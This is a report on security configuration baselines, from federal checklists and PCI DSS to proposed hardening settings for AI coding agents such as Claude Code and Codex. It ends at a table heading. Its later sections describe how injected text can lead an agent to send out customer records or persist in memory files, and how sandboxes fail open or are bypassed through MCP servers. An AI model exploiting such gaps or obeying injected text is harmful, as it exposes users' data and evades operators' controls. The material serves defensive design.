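NIST responded with the National Checklist Program, a public collection of baselines, or checklists, from many authors. It held more than fifty by June 2005 (NIST, 2005). A developer tests and submits a checklist, then NIST screens it and opens it to public review for 30 days before listing it. Under the current order of preference, civilian agencies should look first for a NIST checklist, then for one from DISA, NSA or CISA, then for the vendor's own, and only then for anything else in the collection (Quinn and Heiserman). A CIS Benchmark therefore normally comes last. Quinn and Heiserman also advise organisations to consider whether a product has a checklist when choosing it, which gives vendors a reason to write one.

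FedRAMP is the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, and a company without its certification will struggle to sell to agencies. Cloudaware's *CM-6 Configuration Settings (L)(M)(H)* reproduces FedRAMP's older rule on settings, which required providers to use the Defense Department's STIGs. If there was no STIG for a product, they had to use the CIS Benchmark, up to the stricter Level 2 profile, and they could write their own baseline only if CIS had none. The rule also called for checklists in the standard machine-readable formats. Although it put military baselines first, it made the volunteers' lists compulsory more directly than any other federal rule described here.

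The monitoring was less exact than the rule because, in monthly reports, providers could combine new findings from their configuration checks into a single item on their list of planned fixes. The number of open items was therefore a poor measure of how many settings had failed.

FedRAMP launched new rules on 24 June 2026, and companies with existing certifications must adopt them by 1 January 2027, MeriTalk reported. The settings control in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* still requires providers to use "common secure configurations" and to document and approve deviations. But it leaves the organisation to specify which configurations, and FedRAMP adds no values or guidance of its own. The page does not repeat or withdraw the old ranking. Providers may well keep using STIGs and CIS Benchmarks, but an assessor relying on this page alone could not require them.

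The new rules rely more on automation and on the provider's own advice. One of the security outcomes in FedRAMP's *Service Configuration* (2026) is that providers manage configuration automatically and persistently review it for drift, the gradual departure of a system's settings from the approved ones. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires each provider to give customers instructions for its most powerful administrator accounts and to explain the security effects of the settings that only those accounts can change. FedRAMP uses "should" rather than "must" for publishing this guidance, shipping those accounts with the recommended secure settings, and letting customers export their settings in a machine-readable format.

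Under the 2007 desktop order, the government chose hundreds of values itself and tried to impose them on its agencies. FedRAMP in 2026 instead requires the vendor to recommend values, and a draft rule in its *Agency Use* (2026) requires agencies to read the recommendations and configure the relevant settings. A vendor can keep such a guide current more easily than a committee can, which would suit a fast-changing product like an AI agent, but the vendor also decides what counts as secure.

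### Card companies and their contracts

Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB released a joint standard, PCI DSS, in 2004, according to IBM's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard 4.0.1 (PCI DSS 4.0.1)*. This was four years after the White House meeting where executives heard about Visa's rules for merchants. The five brands set up a council to maintain the standard. They did not need a law to require it, because a shop usually accepts it in its contract with the bank that processes its card payments. A shop that refuses risks no longer being able to take cards.

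The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies to develop and maintain configuration standards for all systems within its scope (Requirement 2.2.1). These configuration standards must address known vulnerabilities and be "consistent with industry-accepted system hardening standards or vendor hardening recommendations". Companies must also confirm that the settings are in place before or immediately after they connect a new system to their live network.

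The Council lists CIS, NIST, the International Organization for Standardization, the Cloud Security Alliance and product vendors as sources of advice in the guidance beside the requirement, but the requirement itself does not name any baseline. A company could follow the CIS Benchmark and set root login to `no`, or follow a vendor's guide that permits root to log in with a key, and argue that it had met the requirement either way. With this wording, the Council doesn't have to revise its standard whenever CIS publishes a new edition, but two compliant companies may have different settings.

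Assessors read the company's documents, interview its staff and examine the settings on actual systems. A scanner can do much of the settings check but can't determine whether the written standard is adequate. *Considerations for Meeting PCI DSS Configuration Standards* (2025), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, describes two common mistakes. Some companies offer a standard installation image as their configuration standard, but the assessor wants to see that the settings were documented and approved before the image was made. Others hand over downloaded CIS Benchmarks, but these don't show which profile the company chose or where it departed from CIS's recommendations.

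PCI DSS allows several formal exceptions. A company may keep an insecure service running if it documents the business reason and adds protections that reduce the risk. If a technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written, it can propose a compensating control, another measure that addresses the same risk. Version 4 also introduced a "customized approach", in which the company meets the stated objective in its own way and the assessor designs a test for that method. For hardening, the objective is that all systems are configured securely, consistently and in line with accepted standards or vendor recommendations. An assessor needs more skill to test this than to check settings against a list.

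### Protection in court

State safe harbour laws do not require businesses to adopt a security framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, the first broad law of this kind, gives businesses a defence against tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. To use this defence, a business must have had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework and suits its size, resources and data. The act states that it does not create a minimum standard.

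Ohio's list includes the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, FedRAMP's assessment framework, the CIS Controls and the ISO 27000 family. Firms already subject to certain federal health or banking rules can rely on those rules. PCI DSS counts only when combined with another listed framework. Other states offer different rewards and set different conditions for earning them.

| Law | What a business can gain | What it has to follow |
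|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defence to tort claims after a breach | A listed framework |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar defence | A listed framework, or a reasonable programme as the law describes it |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Protection from punitive damages | A listed framework |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defence to tort claims | A listed framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Protection from class actions, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No named standard |
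| Texas, 2025 | Protection from exemplary damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Requirements that rise with the number of employees |

None of these laws mentions a CIS Benchmark, a STIG or a value for any product's settings. Texas comes closest. Businesses there with fewer than 20 employees need password policies and staff training, but the law does not specify a password length. Those with 20 to 99 employees must follow the basic tier of the CIS Controls. Specific settings can still matter indirectly. An Ohio company that chooses SP 800-53 has to address its control on common secure configurations, and the company's lawyers could offer scan results against a CIS Benchmark as evidence that it did.

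A company learns whether its programme conformed well enough for the Ohio defence only after a data breach, when it has to prove this in court. The act provides no score or certificate that would settle the question. The defence also does not cover claims for breach of contract. Nevada had used a stricter model since 2010. Its law requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with PCI DSS, and protects compliant businesses from damages for a data breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. This made a private contract standard compulsory, along with any revisions the card companies' council adopts.

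### Gatekeepers, scanners and exceptions

Where exact settings became compulsory, one buyer or gatekeeper could withhold something others needed, such as network access or federal business. The 2002 checklist law created no such power, and agencies had to apply a common set of values only after OMB ordered them to. OMB had less power to enforce that order than to issue it. Agencies could miss the deadline and keep their computers running, whereas an airman whose computer had the wrong configuration was supposed to lose network access.

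Machine checks mattered because no auditor could inspect 674 settings by hand on every government desktop. The state laws have no such check and specify the least about settings. PCI DSS falls in between, since assessors examine real systems but also judge documents and explanations. The desktop programme shows that the scanner has to be ready before the deadline. Some validated tools raised errors on particular settings or marked computers as failing because their agencies had chosen stricter values.

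Organisations also need a formal way to grant exceptions to a baseline, because some settings will break things they depend on. An AI agent will need exceptions too, for example to reach an outside website, read a folder of customer records or run commands without approval. An official might reasonably grant each of these on a different day. Together they would let an agent that has read a malicious web page send the customer records to an attacker, so whoever reviews a new request has to see the exceptions already granted.

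## How well baselines work and where they have failed

Nobody measured whether the federal desktop settings reduced attacks, and the wider evidence on baselines is also thin. Insurance claims and network scans suggest that hardening helps, but researchers have not run a controlled trial in which some organisations harden their systems and others carry on as before. The failures are easier to document. Baselines have broken working software and kept bad advice in use, and companies that scored well have still suffered serious breaches.

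### Counts made on paper

The first claims were confident but had little support. When the Windows 2000 settings appeared in July 2002, *Government Sets Security Standard for Win2K* (Olavsrud, 2002) said they secured the system against "most known vulnerabilities and flaws", but cited no test. Clint Kreitner of CIS was more careful and told Route Fifty that the settings would not fully lock a computer down. Two years later, Representative Adam Putnam opened a hearing by citing "at least one estimate" that good vulnerability management could prevent 95 percent of network intrusions, but he didn't name the estimate (House Committee on Government Reform, *Who Might Be Lurking at Your Cyber Front Door?*, 2004). Vulnerability management also includes patching (installing updates that fix known flaws), so even a correct figure would not show how much the settings contributed.

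The same problem affects a slide that CIS executive Curt Dukes presented in *The Value of Security Benchmarks and Controls* (2017). Dukes said basic measures could have prevented 85 to 90 percent of incidents, but the first measure he listed was patching.

Such and colleagues tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures, more systematically in 2019. They invented four firms, drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand, and found that 137 could affect the firms. The scheme's measures fully or partly blocked all but two of those, or 98.5 percent. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, explain that this figure overstates the scheme's protection because it depends on firms installing patches promptly and counts all vulnerabilities as equally important. Attackers only ever use about 5 percent of vulnerabilities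 and choose those worth the effort, so the two that were not blocked could, in principle, be the two that every attacker uses.

CIS has published a similar count for the CIS Controls, its general framework. Security Magazine's *Center for Internet Security (CIS) releases new community defense model for cybersecurity* (2020) reports that the Controls mitigate about 83 percent of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Jarose's *Cyber-Attack Defense* later announced that CIS had begun linking the Benchmarks to ATT&CK, starting with Windows 10. The links help administrators see what a setting is for. But a mapping records a judgement that a safeguard should hinder a technique, and that judgement can be made without testing the safeguard against an attack. The percentage also counts rare and common techniques equally, and an attacker who is blocked can try a technique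 from the other 17 percent.

### What insurance claims suggest

The largest measured effect appears in Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance broker published in 2023. Its analysts matched security questionnaires from client organisations with a year of US claims data, from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted paid claims and also reported incidents that led to no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, they calculated a ratio:

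signal strength = incident rate among firms answering no ÷ incident rate among firms answering yes

The hardening question was whether a firm's management tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". Its ratio was 5.58, almost twice the 2.92 for the next control, limiting administrator rights on desktop computers.

However, 96 percent of firms answered yes to the hardening question. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of firms, but it does give an overall incident rate of 9.6 percent. If that rate applies to the firms that answered this question, 1,000 of them would look roughly like this:

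| Answer on hardening | Firms | Firms with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 960 | 78 | 8% |
| No | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The ratio depends heavily on those 40 firms. If five of the 18 had avoided an incident, the ratio would have fallen to about 4. About four-fifths of all the incidents happened at firms that said they enforced their settings.

The 40 firms probably differed from the rest in other ways. A firm that could not push settings to its own computers in 2021 may also have been slow to patch and short of staff. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so its results can't separate these explanations and can be misleading. For example, requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app) for all administrator accounts had a ratio of 0.85, which, read literally, means the extra check made incidents more likely. A later Marsh McLennan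 report found that firms that rehearse their response to breaches are 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Rehearsals mostly help after an incident has begun, so they may simply be a sign of a well-run firm, and the same may be true of hardening.

The answers were also self-reported, and firms had a reason to say yes: Marsh McLennan notes that a business lacking any of its twelve key controls ran a greater risk of being refused coverage. The question didn't mention CIS, STIGs or any particular setting value, so a firm that enforced poor settings everywhere could truthfully answer yes. If the answers are accurate, the result is evidence for correcting configuration drift, but only indirect evidence for the contents of any baseline.

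Woods and Seymour compared this result with others by gathering 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia, that linked security measures to real incidents. Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, ranked first, ahead of patching promptly. Some of this evidence does not depend on questionnaires. One study scanned the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time and found that those with more open ports, the numbered channels through which computers accept connections, showed more signs of compromise. For system hardening, though, the review relies on Marsh McLennan's figure, so its ranking of hardening does not independently confirm that result.

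A less encouraging study in the review found that the number of addresses and domains web hosting companies managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. Large networks have more to attack, whatever their settings. Banks also suffer many attacks despite investing heavily in security, because criminals target them, so a simple comparison could make their precautions look harmful. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistics can produce such spurious results.

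Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether the firm has it, and they doubt that mandating specific controls would reduce risk much. This is a stronger objection to control frameworks than to baselines, which can specify details such as which accounts need multi-factor authentication. But it still holds for a baseline that a firm applies once and forgets.

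Hardening probably does reduce incidents, since the studies find effects in the same direction and the mechanism is well understood. For example, an attacker cannot use a service that is switched off. The size of the effect and the contribution of almost every individual setting are unknown. Woods and Seymour suggest a public institution that would track which configurations are associated with compromises. For AI agents, such a record would be much more useful if every incident report included the permission mode and sandbox settings in use at the time.

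### Settings that break software

Administrators often leave systems unhardened because they fear breaking them. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) reports on visits to two municipalities in southern Germany that had a hardening guide written for them. One municipality's systems met 12 percent of the guide's rules, and the other's met 35 percent. Staff said they ran many different systems, had to keep them available, and did not want to change what worked.

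The fear has some basis, although only a few rules may cause the problems. When the researchers applied a CIS guide of about 500 rules to a test system at Siemens, the engineering company, they had to leave out nine. Finding those nine is difficult because some rules cause trouble only in combination, so switching rules off one at a time may not reveal the cause, and there are about five billion billion ways to choose nine rules from 500.

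Stöckle and colleagues automated the search for rules that break an organisation's software. They generated 305 different selections of the 507 rules in the CIS Benchmark for one version of Windows 10. The selections form a covering array, which here means that for any four rules, every possible pattern of on and off appears in at least one selection. The program applies each selection to a virtual machine, tests whether the organisation's software still works, and resets the machine. It then uses the results to build a decision tree, a branching chart that separates the selections that broke something from those that did not. The shortest path to a working system shows which rules to leave out.

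In simulations, the researchers planted 201 sets of troublesome rules, including one type of set that was empty, and the method found a correct answer for 77 percent of the sets. Many of the sets were deliberately complicated. When at most six rules together caused a fault, which the researchers consider realistic, the success rate was close to 100 percent. They based the six-rule assumption on studies of ordinary software faults because nobody had comparable data on security settings.

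In another test, on a real task, a short script that created a Windows user with a password and then deleted the user worked on a fresh machine but failed on a hardened one. After 12 hours of testing on two virtual machines, 156 selections of rules had broken the script and 149 had not. The analysis pointed to a single rule, which required passwords of at least 14 characters, while the script's password had six. The script ran on a machine with every rule except that one in place.

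The method correctly identified the cause, but dropping the rule would be a poor remedy. The rule is meant to block six-character passwords, so someone should fix the script instead. A test can show that a setting and a program conflict, but a person has to decide which to change. At Siemens, administrators would also decide whether they needed some other protection in place of the excluded rules.

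The larger obstacle is that few organisations have automatic tests for their older software. Where they do, the researchers estimate that 30 rented cloud machines could finish the job in about two hours for roughly $3. Agents may be easier to test than an old municipal server, because a vendor or customer can replay a set of typical tasks under each combination of restrictions. But a model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next under identical settings, so each combination would need many runs.

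### The rule about changing passwords

For years Microsoft's Windows baseline recommended that organisations make everyone change their password every 60 days, so that a stolen password would work only for a limited time. Microsoft removed the rule in 2019. Aaron Margosis, who announced the change, called periodic expiry "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value".

Microsoft kept its rule requiring routine password changes until 2019, although there had been evidence against it since 2010. That year, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied the password histories of more than 7,700 former accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a change every three months. Many people had made small, predictable changes to the previous password. Someone who knew an old password could guess its replacement within five tries for about 17 percent of accounts. With a stolen file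 of encrypted passwords and an ordinary computer, the researchers could work out about 41 percent of the new ones in seconds each. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to require password changes only when there was evidence of compromise.

Margosis explained that the password-expiry rule was removed outright, instead of being replaced with a longer period, because auditors tend to count the settings that differ from the baseline. An organisation with much better protections, such as multi-factor authentication and a list of banned passwords, would still have been marked down for letting passwords last a year. It might have gone back to 60 days to satisfy the auditor. With no recommended value, each organisation could choose its own period without failing a check.

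Other publishers did not follow at once. CIS raised its recommended maximum password age for Windows from 60 days to 365, but did not accept passwords that never expire. A company that followed Microsoft's and NIST's advice to turn off expiry would then fail the CIS check. PCI DSS, the card companies' standard, kept a 90-day change as one option for accounts protected only by a password. Once auditors and contracts adopt a rule, its original publisher can no longer withdraw it alone.

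Every CIS entry already includes a rationale, but in the password case no one had to check by a set date that the rationale still held. An agent baseline would need such review dates more, because some of its restrictions will reflect mistakes that this year's models make.

### One rule in different surroundings

A scanner may correctly report a wrong setting but give a poor idea of how much it matters. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) measured this using 9,967 findings that two commercial cloud security platforms had graded HIGH. The findings came from eight production environments, most of them on Amazon's cloud. Goldberg and Engelberg work for Sola Security and were testing the company's own AI agent.

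The platforms assign each rule a severity in advance. Across 99,073 findings of all severities, each of 599 rules gave the same severity regardless of the machine. The agent instead investigated each finding separately. It worked out how an attacker might exploit the fault, then checked the state of the affected resource, what was connected to it, and what other security products had recorded.

In one of the researchers' examples, a firewall rule lets any address on the internet reach a port meant for administrators. A scanner grades it HIGH. The agent finds that the rule applies only to internal load balancers, which distribute traffic within the company and can't be reached from outside. It lowers the grade, but only to MEDIUM, because someone already inside the network could still use the port.

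| Result for the 9,967 HIGH findings | Share |
|---|---|
| Lowered | 58.5% |
| Raised to CRITICAL | 16.6% |
| Unchanged | 24.9% |

The agent re-graded some findings because of facts that the researchers could look up through a cloud provider's interface. The most common of these facts was that the resource was idle or attached to nothing, and the next most common was that nobody could reach it from the internet. Of 138 rules, 62 produced some findings whose grade the agent lowered and others whose grade it raised. For 57 of those 62, both happened within a single environment, so a better fixed grade for each rule would not solve the problem. In about half of the verdicts the researchers analysed, the deciding fact lay outside the resource that the scanner had flagged, and in 19 percent it came from another product's data.

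The researchers then checked the agent's facts against live systems. Where they could verify the deciding fact, it was right 99.4 percent of the time. If every finding they could not check counts as wrong, the figure is 81.8 percent. The checks covered only one of the two platforms and tested the fact, not the grade. The agent could have correctly found that a machine was idle but missed a more serious problem with it.

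Some of the downward movement follows from the design. The agent needed more evidence to raise a grade than to lower one, and a HIGH finding could fall to three lower grades but rise to only one. The researchers also had no record of actual attacks, so they cannot show that the findings the agent upgraded were more likely to lead to a breach. The rules belonged to commercial vendors, and some concerned vulnerable software rather than settings, so the 75 percent is not an error rate for CIS Benchmarks. The study does establish fairly well that a grade fixed in advance is a poor guide to which of two faults to repair first.

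The same would be true of agents. A check that finds `bypassPermissions` switched on would report the same fault whether the agent is confined to an empty test machine or connected to a company's payroll.

### Target's certificate

In September 2013, assessors certified that the retailer Target complied with PCI DSS. About two months later, attackers began stealing card numbers from its checkout terminals. They had entered Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and they took about 40 million card numbers before the company stopped them in December.

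Consultants from Verizon tested Target's network in the weeks after the breach. The journalist Brian Krebs described their confidential report in *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015). Once the consultants were inside the core network, nothing stopped them from reaching the cash registers. In one test, they took over a deli scale in one store and then communicated with cash registers in another. Target had a password policy, but people were not following it. The consultants found servers with weak or default administrator passwords, and within a week they cracked 86 percent of about 547,000 passwords.

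Changing default passwords is among the oldest advice in hardening, and PCI DSS already required it. But the certificate and the consultants' findings may both have been accurate. An assessor examines the systems that handle cards, usually by sampling, and reports on their condition at the time. The consultants examined the wider network three months later. The attackers also started outside the card systems and worked inwards.

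The card companies instead blamed such breaches on noncompliance. In 2009, after a breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that had also passed its assessment, Visa's Ellen Richey said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of the breach. That may have been literally true, since investigators who search a hacked network will nearly always find some requirement that it failed. But treating every breach as proof of noncompliance means that breaches can't count as evidence against the standard or the assessors. It also doesn't help buyers, who have to decide whether to trust a certificate before they know if a breach will happen.

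The Target breach shows that a company can pass certification and still have faults that a simple scan would have caught, because the scan has to cover the right machines and someone has to repeat it. But one breach does not show that certification is useless. That would take a comparison of breach rates at similar companies with and without certificates.

### When the vendor changes the default

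The failures described so far involve organisations that tried to use a standard, but many never try. Stöckle and colleagues cite earlier work in which Windows 10 and Microsoft Office, as installed, met on average only about 18 percent of the corresponding CIS rules. Users who never change the default settings stay at that level. Dell tried to address this when Windows 2000 was still on sale by offering computers already set to match the CIS Benchmark. The Register reported that few users activated the settings themselves, and that Dell hoped to protect more machines by doing it for them.

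Amazon made a comparable change for its whole customer base. Companies store files on its cloud in containers called buckets, and a mistake in a bucket's permissions can let anyone on the internet read the files. In 2018 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides such mistakes. For more than four years, customers who created buckets through scripts and other programs had to switch it on themselves, as security guides recommended. In April 2023 Amazon began switching it on for every new bucket, however the customer created it, but did not change existing buckets. Owners who want a public bucket, for example to host a website, can still turn the setting off.

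Datadog reported in *State of Cloud Security* (2024) that the block covered 79 percent of its customers' buckets, up from 73 percent a year earlier, and that Amazon's new default was a likely reason. But the share of buckets that were public stayed at about 1.5 percent. Both years' figures date from after Amazon changed the default, so they cannot show what happened when the change took effect. Wider awareness of the problem may also explain part of the rise in coverage.

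The 1.5 percent figure may have stayed flat for at least two reasons. Many public buckets are probably older than the new default, which did not change existing buckets. Others are public on purpose, and no default should change those. Goldberg and Engelberg cite a controlled study of more than 1,000 buckets in which over 80 percent of standard public-access alerts were false positives, so the number of public buckets is a poor measure of leaks. A proper test of the default's effect would compare accidental exposures among buckets created shortly before and after April 2023.

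Even so, the new default reached customers who had never read a hardening guide, which a recommendation could not do. A bucket now stays closed unless someone opens it, so the work falls to people who want the riskier setting. But a vendor can rarely change a default on systems already in use without breaking some of them. Amazon changed its default only for new buckets, and Debian likewise restricted root login only on new installations.

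Vendors update agent software often and can change its default settings for existing users as well as new ones. A change that makes the defaults safer or looser could therefore spread in days, rather than only as customers replace old systems. Customers who never recorded the old settings might not notice if the new ones were looser.

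## Which restrictions an agent baseline could set

If a vendor can change every customer's settings within days, its choice of settings matters a good deal. The nearest thing to an official starting point is the set of ten key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

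Most of what a baseline could use comes under the first practice. An agent should have only the access its task requires (least privilege). Where possible, it should run on machines that the operator creates for one task and then discards. It should reach the network only through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway, and operators should be able to block, contain or terminate it quickly. These are goals, so a baseline would have to turn them into specific settings for particular products.

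NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A careless file permission on a server may do no harm for years because an attacker has to get in and find it first, whereas an agent is already inside. So an agent baseline has to cover the gaps around each restriction and what happens when the restriction fails to start.

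The agencies also want operators to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits, but a scanner can only confirm that the instructions exist. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Files and processes

The basic setting is a sandbox that lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder, so a mistaken or malicious command can't delete someone's photographs or alter another project. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way by default, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default. Both sandboxes normally let commands read far more files than they can change, including files that hold passwords and keys. A stricter baseline entry could require Claude Code's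 `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which hides the home directory from sandboxed commands.

A scanner can read these values and then test them. For Claude Code, an auditor prompts the model to create a file in the home directory and checks that the attempt fails. Typing the command directly into Claude Code usually wouldn't test the sandbox, because typed commands usually run outside it. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program inside the Codex sandbox. This suits an automated scanner better because the test doesn't depend on whether a model tries to create the file.

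Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so a sandbox rule that hides a folder doesn't stop the model's built-in file reader from opening it. A baseline entry should use a permission rule that denies reading the folder, which applies to both the file reader and sandboxed commands. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit instead. Codex had a comparable fault. Before version 0.150.0, its Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to any path they could not evaluate (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). A scanner that read only the configuration would have passed machines running those older versions, so a baseline needs a minimum version for each product as well as a list of required settings.

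The restriction blocks some ordinary work. Docker, which programmers use to run software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and exempting Docker commands from the sandbox gives them the user's full access. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so a company that requires it has to move its Windows users to WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows.

Running the whole agent in a disposable container or virtual machine closes more of the gaps and lets the operator discard anything the agent leaves behind. An auditor would have to confirm that the environment really is disposable. OpenAI's example container for Codex, for instance, keeps command history and configuration between starts. Discarding the environment also deletes any unfinished work that hasn't been saved elsewhere.

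### Network access

An egress allowlist is a list of the only network destinations an agent may contact. This restriction makes it harder for an agent to send stolen data to an unknown address or download a harmful program from one. A scanner can check it by trying one listed host and one unlisted host. The main drawback is that agents constantly need the network to install packages and read documentation.

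GitHub, where many companies keep their code, saves customers a lot of that work with a ready-made list for its Copilot cloud agent. The list allows the usual sources of operating system packages and containers, along with package registries for twelve programming languages. But it is broad, and strangers upload much of the software on those registries.

A permitted domain name can also lead to an unexpected address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code has refused to connect if the name leads to the user's own machine or to the address where cloud servers look up their own details, which often include temporary credentials. Earlier versions connected wherever the name pointed.

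### Credentials and identity

The safest way to let an agent use a secret is to hide its value from the agent. Claude Code can do this with masking. An administrator lists a credential, such as a GitHub access token, and the hosts that may receive it. Commands then receive only a placeholder. When a command sends a request to a permitted host, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real token. If injected text causes the agent to print the token and post it elsewhere, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

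A scanner can check this by having a sandboxed command print the variable. However, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the baseline would have to include one. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file outright, so tools that log in with that file stop working. Codex's cloud version uses a simpler method. It makes secrets available while it prepares the machine and removes them before the agent starts.

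The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, although it covers testing environments and excludes production. An expiry limit is easy to specify exactly. For example, a baseline could require every agent credential to expire within eight hours, and a scanner could check the expiry date. An agent working on a twelve-hour task would then need a way to renew its access.

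It is harder to settle whose credential an agent should use. If a programmer's agent works with the programmer's own token, the code host's records can't show which of them deleted a branch. The CIS rule on root login exists largely to avoid the same problem among human administrators. NIST is publishing a series of posts on identity (which agent is acting), authentication (how it proves that) and authorisation (what it may do). The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), sets out principles, and a community would still have to derive checkable rules from them. One possible rule is that no agent may hold a token issued to a person. A scanner could check this by looking up each token's owner, but the rule would cut agents off from services that offer accounts only to people.

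### Tools and MCP servers

Codex lets an administrator list the approved MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enables a server only if the list matches both its name and its identity, which is either the command that starts the server or its web address. An empty list disables all MCP servers. A scanner can compare the configuration file with the organisation's approved list. This restriction keeps out servers that nobody has examined, but staff have to wait for approval before connecting a new one.

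This entry deserves high priority because an agent can use MCP servers to get around the other restrictions. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and GitHub's firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers. An agent with a perfect egress allowlist could still reach the open internet through a server that fetches web pages.

A server can also change after someone approves it and still have a matching address. For example, whoever runs a remote server could add a tool that deletes records. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool marked as destructive, but it relies on the tool's developer to mark it.

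### Permission mode

A baseline could forbid the modes that skip review. In Claude Code, an administrator does this by setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`. In Codex, the administrator lists the approval policies and sandbox modes that users may choose. A scanner can check either tool's settings by reading its configuration file. This restriction affects unattended jobs most, because nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has started scripted runs in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode. In these runs, it denies any call that needs approval unless that approval was arranged in advance.

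The scanner has to check Codex's approval and sandbox settings together, because the effect of one depends on the other. With `approval_policy` set to `never` and the sandbox set to `read-only`, Codex can only read files and never asks for more access, which is one of its safest configurations. If the sandbox is set to `danger-full-access` instead, Codex can do anything the user can do, without asking. A rule that failed every machine with `approval_policy` set to `never` would reject both configurations.

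The community would also have to decide whether a model may approve actions in place of a person. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone turns on a separate reviewing agent, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) calls "a safer default". Requiring a person's approval may add little, since Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. As a compromise, the baseline could accept a model's review at Level 1 and require a person's approval at Level 2 for irreversible actions.

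Any list of permitted modes will also go out of date. Codex used to have a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which required approval before every command that could change something. OpenAI's sample file for administrators still included it in June 2026, but OpenAI removed the policy on 20 August. According to Vaughan, sessions with `untrusted` in their configuration now fail to start. A baseline that had required the strictest setting in June would have stopped people from using Codex by the end of the summer.

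### Memory and stored instructions

Agents read instruction files at the start of a session, and some keep notes between sessions. If an attacker's text gets into those files, the agent may follow it long after the web page or email it came from is gone. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to restrict such "persistence mechanisms". A baseline could do this by making the files read-only for the agent. Codex does so by default for its own configuration folders and for the folder where Git, the version control program, keeps a project's history. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing its settings, skills and hooks (small programs that the harness runs automatically).

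A scanner can try to write to a protected file, or compare each file's fingerprint with that of an approved copy. The comparison shows whether the text has changed, but not whether it was harmful to begin with. The protection also interferes with legitimate updates. In Claude Code, a `git merge` fails if it needs to replace a protected file, and a person has to finish the merge.

A related problem is that agents that talk to several people may carry content from one conversation into another. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as Telegram, can restrict who may trigger an action. However, the project warns that a stranger's earlier message may still influence the agent when its owner next gives it a task. A setting called `contextVisibility` filters what the model sees on supported channels, but stricter filtering makes the agent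 less able to help with a group discussion.

### Logs and a way to stop

Logging prevents little by itself, but investigators need it. Codex can log each tool call, its result, and whether a person or a rule approved it, and send the records to a company's own log system. OpenAI leaves this logging off by default. A scanner can check that it works by running a harmless command and looking for the matching record. The records should go somewhere the agent can't edit them. Logged prompts may expose source code or customers' details, so Codex leaves out the text of prompts unless an administrator asks for it.

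A stop control is harder to express as a setting, because a change to the central policy may not reach a running agent quickly. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code checks for a new policy once an hour if the policy comes from Anthropic's servers, and every 30 minutes if it comes through device management software. An agent could delete many files in that time. A stop control therefore has to kill the process, cut its network connection or revoke its credentials.

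To check that an agent can be stopped, the baseline would need a drill rather than a setting to look up. The operator starts a harmless run, triggers the stop, and measures how long the agent keeps acting. The baseline might require that the agent take no further actions more than 60 seconds after the stop. The Australian guidance also recommends testing emergency shutdowns. An abrupt stop can leave a database half converted, so the drill should include recovery.

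### What four products ship

The table compares the shipped defaults of four agents. Each date shows when the documentation (or, for most Codex entries, Vaughan) described the setting. Some OpenClaw entries have only a year.

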